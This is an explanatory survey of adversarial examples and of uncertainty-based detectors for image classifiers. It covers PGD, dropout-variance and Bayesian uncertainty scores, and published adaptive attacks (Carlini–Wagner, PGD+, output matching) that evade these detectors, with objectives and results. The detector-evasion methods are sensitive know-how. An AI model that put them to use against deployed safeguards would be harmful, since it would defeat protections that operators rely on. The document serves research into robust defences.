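# Adversarial Training of Uncertainty-Based Detectors Against Fully Informed Attackers

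## Detectors, uncertainty scores and the informed attacker

Adversarial training of detectors is a method for protecting machine-learning models against manipulated inputs. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, can make mistakes when an attacker slightly changes an input. A detector checks each input alongside the classifier and either accepts it or rejects it as suspicious. Many detectors catch most manipulated inputs when the attacker ignores the detector, but often catch almost nothing when the attacker knows how the detector works and designs inputs to get past it.

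The proposed remedy is for the defender to mount that attack first. During training, the defender uses full knowledge of the detector to find inputs that get past it, trains it on those inputs, and repeats this as the detector changes. The question is whether this works, especially for detectors that rely on the classifier's own uncertainty. These are hard to defend because an attacker who controls the input also has considerable control over how certain the classifier is.

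### Adversarial examples and how an attacker finds them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input $x$, a distance measure $D$ and a small number $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, a changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong. The definition assumes that changes this small do not alter what the picture shows, so the right label for $x$ is still the right label for $x'$.

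A budget needs a stated norm. Under L-infinity, $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel, and the attacker may change every pixel by that much. Under L2, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly across many. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have no reason to respect either limit. They defend the convention by arguing that a defence which fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too.

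The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. Training a network uses the gradient of the loss (a number that is high when the prediction is bad) with respect to the network's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each step is

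$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the true label, $\alpha$ for the step size, and $\Pi$ for the projection that pulls the result back inside the budget.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. Follow one pixel value through such an attack:

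1. The original value is 120, so the attacker may use anything from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 125.
2. The gradient shows that a higher value would raise the loss. The attacker adds 2 and gets 127.
3. The gradient has the same sign again. Adding 2 gives 129, which is outside the budget, and the projection sets the value to 128.
4. The other pixels have moved in the meantime, and the gradient here may now change sign. The attacker subtracts 2 and gets 126.

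All 3,072 values of the image change in this way at once. If the classifier still gives the right answer after seven steps, the attacker can take more steps or start again from another random point. Two older attacks are simpler versions of PGD. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, and the basic iterative method (BIM) omits the random start. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer.

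PGD searches for adversarial examples, and its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that ordinary gradient attacks will not do much better on those networks. Some other defences distort the gradients, so PGD fails even though successful attacks exist. This false robustness is called gradient masking, and it could explain any good result for a detector.

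### From a score to a decision

Most detectors compute a score $s(x)$, a single number meant to be high for suspicious inputs. The system rejects $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by the defender. Defenders usually set $\tau$ to a percentile of the detector's scores on clean inputs held back from training. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use the 95th percentile of the clean scores, separately for each predicted class, so that about one clean input in twenty is rejected. On test images, the actual share was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

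The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that rejects every input has a perfect detection rate. The attacker cares about the bypass rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.

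The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold and is the chance that a random adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean input. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that attacks tend to get lower suspicion scores than clean inputs. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three attacks score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The attack has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 78%. But a defender who can tolerate no false alarms must put the threshold at 0.6, which catches only one of the three attacks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) decline to report the AUC in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, essentially because it gives credit for performance at false alarm rates that nobody would accept.

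"True positive rate" means different things in different papers. Stutz and colleagues count *clean* inputs as the positives, so their "99% true positive rate" describes a threshold at which the system rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs that it classifies correctly. It does not measure how many attacks the system catches. Vashagh and Razavi-Far count adversarial examples as the positives, so their "true positive rate at 1% false positive rate" is the detection rate at nearly the same threshold setting. The AUC stays the same if one swaps the classes and also reverses the sign of the score, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, so it does not depend on which class counts as positive.

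A system that can reject inputs needs its own definition of error rate under attack. Stutz and colleagues consider only the test inputs for which some version within the budget passes the threshold. Their robust error with rejection is the share of these inputs for which some version both passes and is misclassified. Dividing by all test inputs, or counting a rejected clean image as an error, would give a different figure for the same system.

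### Uncertainty scores

A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into class probabilities that add up to one. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the top probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top probability as a baseline for detecting a network's ordinary mistakes, and on CIFAR-10 it separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of 93%. But the probability itself is a poor guide to whether a given prediction is right. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 80%, and a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave random noise a top probability of 91%.

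Entropy uses all the class probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

For two classes and natural logarithms, a split of 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.69, the maximum, while 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.06.

Both scores can come from a single run of the network. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed one that needs several. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. If the defender leaves it on after training, each pass runs a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers serves as an approximate measure of how well the training data settled the matter. With $T$ passes and outputs $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the score is

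$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert p_i\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i \Big\rVert^2$$

This is the average squared length of the predictions minus the squared length of the average prediction, and it equals the summed variance of the outputs. Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes. Three passes over two classes are enough to see how it behaves:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Average prediction | Average squared length | Squared length of average | U |
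|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes agree | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.92, 0.08) | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.8205 | 0.8200 | 0.0005 |
| Passes disagree | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.6933 | 0.5200 | 0.1733 |

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector on MNIST with a threshold of 0.02. At that threshold, the system would accept the input in the top row and reject the one in the bottom row.

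The variance score measures only disagreement between passes. If all three passes give (0.5, 0.5), as they might for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, then $U$ is zero although the entropy is at its maximum. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, consider this an advantage, since an ambiguous digit is not an attack. They recommend a related score, the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single passes. For the bottom row of the table that is 0.67 − 0.48 = 0.19, and for the ambiguous digit it is zero. They also show that the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why the cruder score does about as well. But both scores are also near zero when every pass agrees on the wrong class, which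 is the outcome an attacker wants.

### Why researchers expected attacks to raise uncertainty

The argument for using uncertainty to detect attacks is based on geometry. Natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. Feinman and colleagues reason that a perturbation that doesn't change an image's meaning must push it off this manifold. The training data constrain the network little there, so its predictions should vary when different units are switched off. An attack that only just succeeds also leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where a little randomness is enough to change the predicted class.

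On MNIST, Feinman and colleagues found that dropout variance rose, as expected, for 98.5% of the images they altered with the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, they ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the classifier got the image wrong and one that continued well past that point. Uncertainty rose for 83.4% of the images in the first version, but for only 4.0% in the second. Neither version took the detector into account. The longer attack moved the image so far into the wrong class's region that the dropout passes agreed again.

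Smith and Gal explain why this should happen. Most attacks work by raising the probability of a wrong class or lowering that of the right one. Probabilities add up to one, so an attack that drives a single wrong class towards certainty drives the entropy towards zero. The mutual information can never exceed the entropy, so it must also fall if the attack goes far enough. They attacked a dropout network on photographs of cats and dogs, using BIM at a budget of 5, and measured an AUC of 7% for entropy and 73% for mutual information. They attribute the low entropy figure partly to the data set, which seems to contain many natural images that are ambiguous to the model.

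A defender could turn an AUC of 7% into one of 93% by reversing the rule and rejecting inputs that look too certain. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports the same pattern, with adversarial inputs looking more certain than clean ones, for three types of model. It suggests rejecting any input whose uncertainty is too far above or below a typical value. That would help against an attacker who overshoots by accident, but an attacker who knows the rule can aim for the typical value.

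Recent work still relies on this expectation. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that adversarial examples show higher feature variance and predictive uncertainty than clean ones, and they build a detector on the difference. Their task is easier than the ones above because the test compares a batch of inputs with a clean reference set and checks whether the batch as a whole differs. The test also allows for the possibility that the attacks are less spread out than clean data.

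### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by what they know of the defence:

- The *oblivious* attacker targets the classifier and does not know that a detector is there.
- The *partly informed* attacker knows what type of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but does not have its parameters. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and hopes that the result also works on the original.
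- The *fully informed* attacker knows the classifier, the detector and all their parameters, and designs the attack against both.

From here on, "informed attacker" means the fully informed one. The literature often calls this attacker "white-box", but the term is ambiguous. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector, because an attacker can know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* includes experiments with white-box attacks in which the attacker does not know the detection scheme. A detector reported to resist white-box attacks may therefore have been tested only against an oblivious attacker, one who does not know about the detector.

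Security researchers judge a defence by whether it withstands an informed attacker. They follow Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, who advised defenders to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to machine learning and call success against an oblivious attacker a bare minimum that in no way suggests a defence will hold against further attacks. A system that withstands the informed attacker also withstands less informed ones. The defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions, including the random choices in dropout. However, the attacker may know how the defender draws them and can average over many draws.

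An informed attacker uses a joint attack, which optimises the input to fool the classifier and pass the detector at the same time. The simplest version adds a term for the detector to the objective and runs the same gradient steps as before. Against a detector that thresholds the highest class probability, Stutz and colleagues only need to maximise the probability of some wrong class within the budget, which achieves both goals. Other detectors require a more carefully chosen objective. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors in their study, including one based on dropout variance, but they warn that the most obvious objective often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

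### Adversarial training with the detector inside the loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training asks for a small loss on the worst version of each input that the attacker could make. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack: with the network fixed, find the $\delta$ that does the most damage. The outer minimisation is the training: with the attacked inputs fixed, adjust the network so that the damage shrinks. In practice the defender runs PGD on each batch of training images, updates the network once on the results, and moves to the next batch, where the attack starts again against the updated network. A classic result in optimisation,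 Danskin's theorem, supports this alternation by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input points the right way for the outer problem. Real networks do not quite meet its conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily all the same.

Adversarial training made their CIFAR-10 network more robust, but it still classified only 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

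The success of adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle its narrow range of perturbations but had no robustness to PGD. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language-model defences, concludes from the work on images that training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimises the perturbations inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there.

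The remedy for detectors carries the same scheme over and changes the inner attack. At each step the defender looks for the perturbed input

$$\tilde{x} = x + \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\left[L(\theta, x + \delta, y) - \lambda\, s(x + \delta)\right]$$

which makes the classifier's loss high and the suspicion score low, and then updates the detector so that $s(\tilde{x})$ goes up while $s(x)$ stays down for clean inputs. The weight $\lambda$ sets how hard the attack works at passing the detector. With $\lambda = 0$ it is an oblivious attack, and the detector never trains on an input that someone designed to get past it. With $\lambda$ above zero the training is detector-aware.

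The source of the score determines what the outer update may change. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, which begins as a copy of the classifier and supplies the score. If the score is instead an uncertainty computed from the classifier's own outputs, the defender can raise it on attacked inputs only by changing the classifier, and each change also alters which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

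## Attack studies of detectors not trained against informed attackers

Detector-aware training is needed only if ordinary detectors fail against informed attackers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples, and attackers who knew the detectors evaded all ten. Most attacks on later defences have also succeeded. Uncertainty-based detectors have been harder to evade than most, and one recent version, which judges queries in batches, still catches many informed attacks.

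### The ten detectors of 2017

Three of the ten detectors use a second neural network to separate clean inputs from attacks. Three use principal component analysis, a linear method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Two are statistical tests. Of the last two, one blurs the image and the other randomises the network, and both check whether the prediction changes. Carlini and Wagner ran the detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with classifiers that reached 99.4% and 91.5% accuracy on clean images.

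They did not fix a perturbation budget. Instead they searched for the smallest change that worked and recorded its average L2 length, the distortion. A detector can therefore help in two ways, by stopping the attack or by forcing it to change the image more. To turn an image $x$ into a chosen wrong class $t$, their attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

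where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw output for class $i$, before the softmax. The second term falls as class $t$ overtakes its nearest rival and stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker finds it by trial.

This attack knows nothing of a detector. To include one, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial". With $N$ ordinary classes and a detector whose output $Z_D(x)$ is positive for suspicious inputs, the merged function is

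$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{for } i \le N \\ (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{for } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier's raw outputs are 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 6 = 9, the highest score, so the system rejects the image. If the detector's output is −0.5, the extra class gets 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the system outputs "cat". This works as long as the largest raw output is positive. The attacker runs the ordinary attack on $G$ with "dog" as the target. Any image that $G$ classifies as "dog" has both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

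Kathrin Grosse and colleagues built a detector by attacking a trained classifier, giving the resulting images an extra "adversarial" label, and training a new network on the clean and attacked images together. On MNIST, this network caught 98.5% of new attacks computed against the original classifier and correctly classified half of the rest. When Carlini and Wagner computed the attack against the new network, it caught none, and the average distortion rose about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. The adversarial examples used in training had all been aimed at the original classifier, which the defender no longer used.

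An attacker did not need the protected network's parameters. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one protected network on each half, and attacked the second using only the first. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with a distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure on unprotected networks.

The table gives the results for the detectors with the clearest figures. The last column is the distortion at which the informed attack both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

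| Detector | Data | Oblivious attacks caught | Distortion without detector | Distortion with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network, reads the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network, reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% (at 28% false alarms) | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout variance | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

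Some detectors failed even against attacks that ignored them. The one that reads inner layers caught 99% of attacks made with two older, weaker methods, but only 81% of those made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, while rejecting more than a quarter of clean images. Another detector, based on principal component analysis, worked on MNIST because the border pixels of its digits are nearly always exactly zero and attacks tend to change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, it could not distinguish clean images from attacked ones. A third compared each image's inner features with those of training images of the predicted class, on the assumption that attacked images lie in sparser regions. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images lay in denser regions than their originals.

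Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The detectors that used a second network did worst, probably because the second network can be fooled in the same way as the first.

### Dropout variance under a joint attack

The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues rejects an image when the predictions vary too much between random passes. Carlini and Wagner used 30 passes. Against oblivious attackers, the detector caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10, the best result of the ten detectors, but only 75% on MNIST.

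They first tried the merged function that had beaten the other detectors, with the variance $U(x)$ in place of the detector's output:

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (1 + U(x) - \tau)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i$$

The extra class has the highest score exactly when $U(x)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, so the function describes the defence correctly. The attack still failed, and the detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

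Gradient descent rarely reached an image that satisfied both conditions, because no single constant $c$ suits both the classifier's part of $G$ and the variance. The classifier's part uses raw outputs, which usually vary by about one order of magnitude during an attack, while the variance is computed from probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude.

For their second attempt, they dropped the variance from the objective. They drew $K$ random settings of the dropout units, treated each as a fixed network with raw outputs $Z_j$, and added up the ordinary attack losses:

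$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If $K$ is large enough and every sampled network gives the target class, a newly sampled network will very probably give it too. The passes therefore agree, which keeps the variance low without the attacker computing it. This attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector 98% of the time.

Evading the detector on CIFAR-10 raised the distortion about fivefold, to 1.1, and Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence they tested that was "not completely broken". They attribute the increase to the random draws, because an attacker who cannot know which units will be off has to fool the whole family of networks. That is almost as hard as fooling a network whose parameters are secret. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples that transfer to an unseen network need about four times the usual distortion. If this explanation is right, scores computed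 from a single fixed pass, such as entropy or the top probability, should not provide the same benefit.

The fivefold increase started from a tiny distortion, and the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked identical to the originals. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 3,072 values by 8 on the 0–255 scale produces an L2 distortion of about 1.7, so a distortion of 1.1 is no larger overall than changes the usual L-infinity budget permits. On MNIST, where the distortion rose to 3.68, the changes were close to visible.

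### What a failed attack proves

The detector caught 60% of informed attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack, but 2% or less in their second attempt. The detector was the same both times, so if they had stopped after the first attack, they would have overestimated its detection rate.

A successful attack shows that a detector fails, and anyone can verify the result by running the altered images through the system and confirming that they stay close to the originals, fool the classifier and pass the detector. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one objective and a limited number of steps, found nothing. Every detection rate measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the rate against the best possible attacker, and nobody knows how far above that rate it lies. Surviving many competent attacks does not prove that a detector works, but such a detector deserves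 more confidence than one that nobody has seriously attacked.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence has been completely specified, using whatever the attacker knows about it. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker can design a new attack. The paper also recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each evade a detector on a different half of the images, reporting them separately suggests 50% detection, even though an attacker who tries both will evade the detector on every image.

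Since 2017, attackers have repeatedly broken newly proposed defences of all kinds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the ten detectors, then seven defences that relied on distorted gradients, out of nine accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and then thirteen more published between 2018 and 2020. In 2026, informed attackers still bypassed fixed confidence and feature scores in 97 to 100% of cases. Adversarial training has kept its measured robustness over this period, but it scales badly to large models.

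*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated all thirteen defences examined, including an adversarially trained detector, using only existing techniques. Most of the inventors had already tried to break their own defences. According to the paper, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. A common mistake in these tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

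They describe their own procedure in detail so that others can follow it:

1. Read the paper and the code for reasons why the original tests might have missed something.
2. Find the one or two components that do the real work and aim at those. A complicated defence often depends on very little.
3. Write the simplest objective that covers these components, and check that a better value of it really means a better attack.
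4. Run gradient descent with many steps and restarts. If the gradients are useless, estimate them from the outputs at nearby points.
5. Look at what goes wrong, revise the objective, and repeat.

The check in step 3 matters most for detectors, as their attack on a noise-based one shows. Kevin Roth and colleagues (2019) had proposed to add random noise to an image and measure how far the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks. For predicted class $y$, rival class $i$ and noise $\delta$, their score is

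$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\right]}_{\text{rival's lead under noise}} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{\text{lead without noise}}$$

where $z$ stands for the raw outputs. A clean image might have a lead of 5 that noise reduces to 4.8, for a score of 0.2. An image that has only just crossed into the wrong class might lead by 0.3 and fall behind by 1 under noise, for a score of 1.3. PGD goes far past the boundary, so its image might lead by 20 and keep 14, for a score of 6. The detector rejects both attacks, one for being fragile and the other for being too confident.

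Roth and colleagues had tested an attack that averages over the noise, and it mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues saw why. Averaging made the images less fragile, but the objective still rewarded unlimited confidence, so even a perfect optimiser would have produced images that the detector rejects. They replaced the objective. The attacker takes a clean image $x_t$ of another class and changes $x$ until its raw outputs match:

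$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The altered image then has the confidence of an ordinary clean image of the wrong class. Roth and colleagues reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8. Matching the outputs cut the rate to 17%, and averaging the new objective over the noise cut it to zero, below the false alarm rate. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise and thousands of passes per image, did no better.

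This attack is a concern for any detector that relies on a score computed from the classifier's outputs alone. If the attacker can exactly reproduce the outputs of a clean image, then entropy, top probability and every other function of those outputs will be normal too. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching outputs in this way is hard when the classifier has been adversarially trained, and they leave open how well the same detector would work with such a classifier.

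They also found that several defences combining adversarial training with another idea were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. One defence used an activation function that makes the network's outputs jump erratically with tiny changes in the input. These jumps blocked attacks, including the one the defender used in training. The adversarially trained version had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack, but an attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each image reduced this to 0.16%.

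### Lowering uncertainty and changing the label together

An attacker who faces an uncertainty score wants a wrong label that the network gives with ordinary certainty. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, write both aims into one objective. For a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, the attacker minimises

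$$\log p_y(x+\delta) \;+\; \frac{\mu}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left\lVert p^{(r)}(x+\delta) - \bar p(x+\delta)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the ordinary network assigns to the true class, $p^{(r)}$ is the prediction of the $r$-th randomised pass, and $\bar p$ is the average over $R$ passes. The first term falls as the true class becomes less likely. The second is the variance score multiplied by a weight $\mu$, and it falls as the predictions of the passes become more similar.

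The choice of weight can determine whether an attack evades detection. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.05 and a variance of 0.17, and another leaves it with a probability of 0.10 and a variance of 0.01. If the detector flags variances above 0.02, only the second evades it.

| | log of true-class probability | Variance | Objective at μ = 1 | Objective at μ = 10 |
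|---|---|---|---|---|
| First perturbation | −3.00 | 0.17 | −2.83 | −1.30 |
| Second perturbation | −2.30 | 0.01 | −2.29 | −2.20 |

At $\mu = 1$ the attacker prefers the first perturbation, which the detector rejects, and at $\mu = 10$ the attacker prefers the second. The first term can fall without limit but the variance cannot exceed one, so when the weight $\mu$ is small, the attack can keep increasing confidence in the wrong label instead of evading the detector.

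Sheikholeslami and colleagues used this objective to test their own detector, which refines dropout by choosing which units to switch off to minimize the variance. The idea is that clean images will then have low variance and attacked ones will not. Against a mixture of oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUC of 76.0%, compared with 71.7% for ordinary dropout. Against the informed attack on photographs of cats and dogs, its AUC hardly fell, and fewer attacks changed the label.

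That result is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack took only one gradient step and tried weights no higher than 1. The step uses the gradient at the clean image, where the variance is usually already low, so that gradient probably carries little information about how to lower the variance after the label has changed.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, solve the problem by pursuing the two aims one after the other. Their attack, PGD+, spends 40 steps changing the label, then another 40 lowering the entropy of the average prediction, while staying within the budget around the original image. Since the prediction is already wrong when the second stage begins, making the network surer of it helps with both aims, and there is no weight to tune. They found this stronger than 80 steps on a weighted sum of the two. Carlini and Wagner had used a similar order against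 the detector that measures how densely training images surround an input. They first found an adversarial example, then searched from there for one that also got past the detector.

PGD+ targeted Bayesian neural networks, which treat the weights as uncertain. Bayesian inference produces a distribution over the weights given the training data, called the posterior, and a prediction is the average over many networks drawn from it. Dropout approximates this with little computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most faithful method because it draws from the true posterior in the limit of long runs, but it is practical only for small networks. If dropout variance failed only because dropout approximates the posterior badly, better inference should help.

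Several groups had claimed that making a network Bayesian improves its robustness. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported that Bayesian networks were considerably more robust without adversarial training. But they made the attacks against a non-Bayesian network and then transferred them to the Bayesian one. Such attacks are far easier to withstand than attacks made against the Bayesian network itself.

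Feng and colleagues gave the attacker the full posterior, with ten networks sampled at each step. They tested detection on an even mixture of clean and attacked images. The system rejects the most uncertain images first, and the score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. Random rejection scores 50%. A detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5% by their approximation, or about 15% by exact calculation. They used the usual perturbation budgets, including 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10.

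| Inference method | Data | One-step attack on label | PGD on label only | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | MNIST | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FashionMNIST | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Function-space variational inference | CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the scores are close to the worst possible, even for function-space variational inference, a recent approximation with good uncertainty estimates on ordinary data. The detector mostly rejects clean images and accepts attacked ones. PGD produces nearly all of this effect even though its objective doesn't include uncertainty, because, as Smith and Gal explained, pushing an image hard towards a wrong class also lowers the entropy. The same detectors score well against the one-step attack,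 which is another reason to discount the one-step test by Sheikholeslami and colleagues.

Better inference helped somewhat. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above chance on MNIST under both versions of PGD. On FashionMNIST it did much better than the approximations but fell below 50%. The networks had only about 100,000 parameters, and it isn't known whether larger ones would do better, because running the method on them takes something close to a supercomputer.

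Feng and colleagues also checked the code behind earlier claims. One group had reported, in two papers, 97% accuracy under PGD on MNIST for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but the corrected figure was 2.2%. The group's attack code averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of taking the gradient for the averaged prediction. Very large raw outputs also overflowed, which left many images with a gradient of zero, and the code applied the softmax twice, so the attack optimised the wrong quantity.

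Smith and Gal's code had the same double softmax, cropped noisy images incorrectly, and leaked information between images in the same test batch. Once these errors were corrected, mutual information detected attacks no better than chance and no better than entropy. The 73% AUC that Smith and Gal measured for mutual information is therefore no longer evidence that it resists even an oblivious attacker. Other researchers have since attacked Dirichlet models, which estimate uncertainty in a single pass.

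Feng and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks need adversarial training designed for them. Earlier work combining the two measured only whether an attack changes the predicted label, not how it affects the uncertainty.

### Judging queries in batches

USAD, a test by Zhou and colleagues, is the best current case for using uncertainty without adversarial training. It compares whole batches of queries with clean reference images, so differences too small to detect in one image may become detectable across fifty.

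Grosse and colleagues proposed an early batch test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average position of two groups in a feature space. Carlini and Wagner found that it could not distinguish 100 attacked MNIST images, or even 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, from clean ones, although the attacker did not know about the test. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a test measures the wrong property, because attacks may change the spread of the features while barely changing their average. Their USAD test measures two kinds of spread, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

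The first is the spread across the batch. For a batch $Z$ and a similarity function $\ell$ that equals one for identical features and falls towards zero for distant ones, the spread is

$$\hat V(Z) = 1 - \text{average of } \ell(f(z_i), f(z_j)) \text{ over all pairs } i \neq j$$

and the statistic, called variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between the query batch and the reference set. If two clean images have an average similarity of 0.5 and two queries 0.7, the spreads are 0.5 and 0.3 and the statistic is 0.04.

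The second statistic is the spread around each image. USAD adds faint random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two groups. It then combines the two statistics, allowing for how they vary on clean data. To set the threshold, it pools the queries with the reference images, randomly splits them into two groups 100 times, and takes the 95th percentile of the resulting values. If the queries come from the same source as the reference set, the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

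For the informed attack, Zhou and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on the classifier's loss minus the test statistic, with full access to both and a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. Each entry in the table is the share of fully adversarial CIFAR-10 batches that the test flagged.

| Statistic | Attack | 10 queries | 20 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across the batch | Oblivious | 100% | 100% | 100% |
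| | Informed | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Spread around each image | Oblivious | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| | Informed | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
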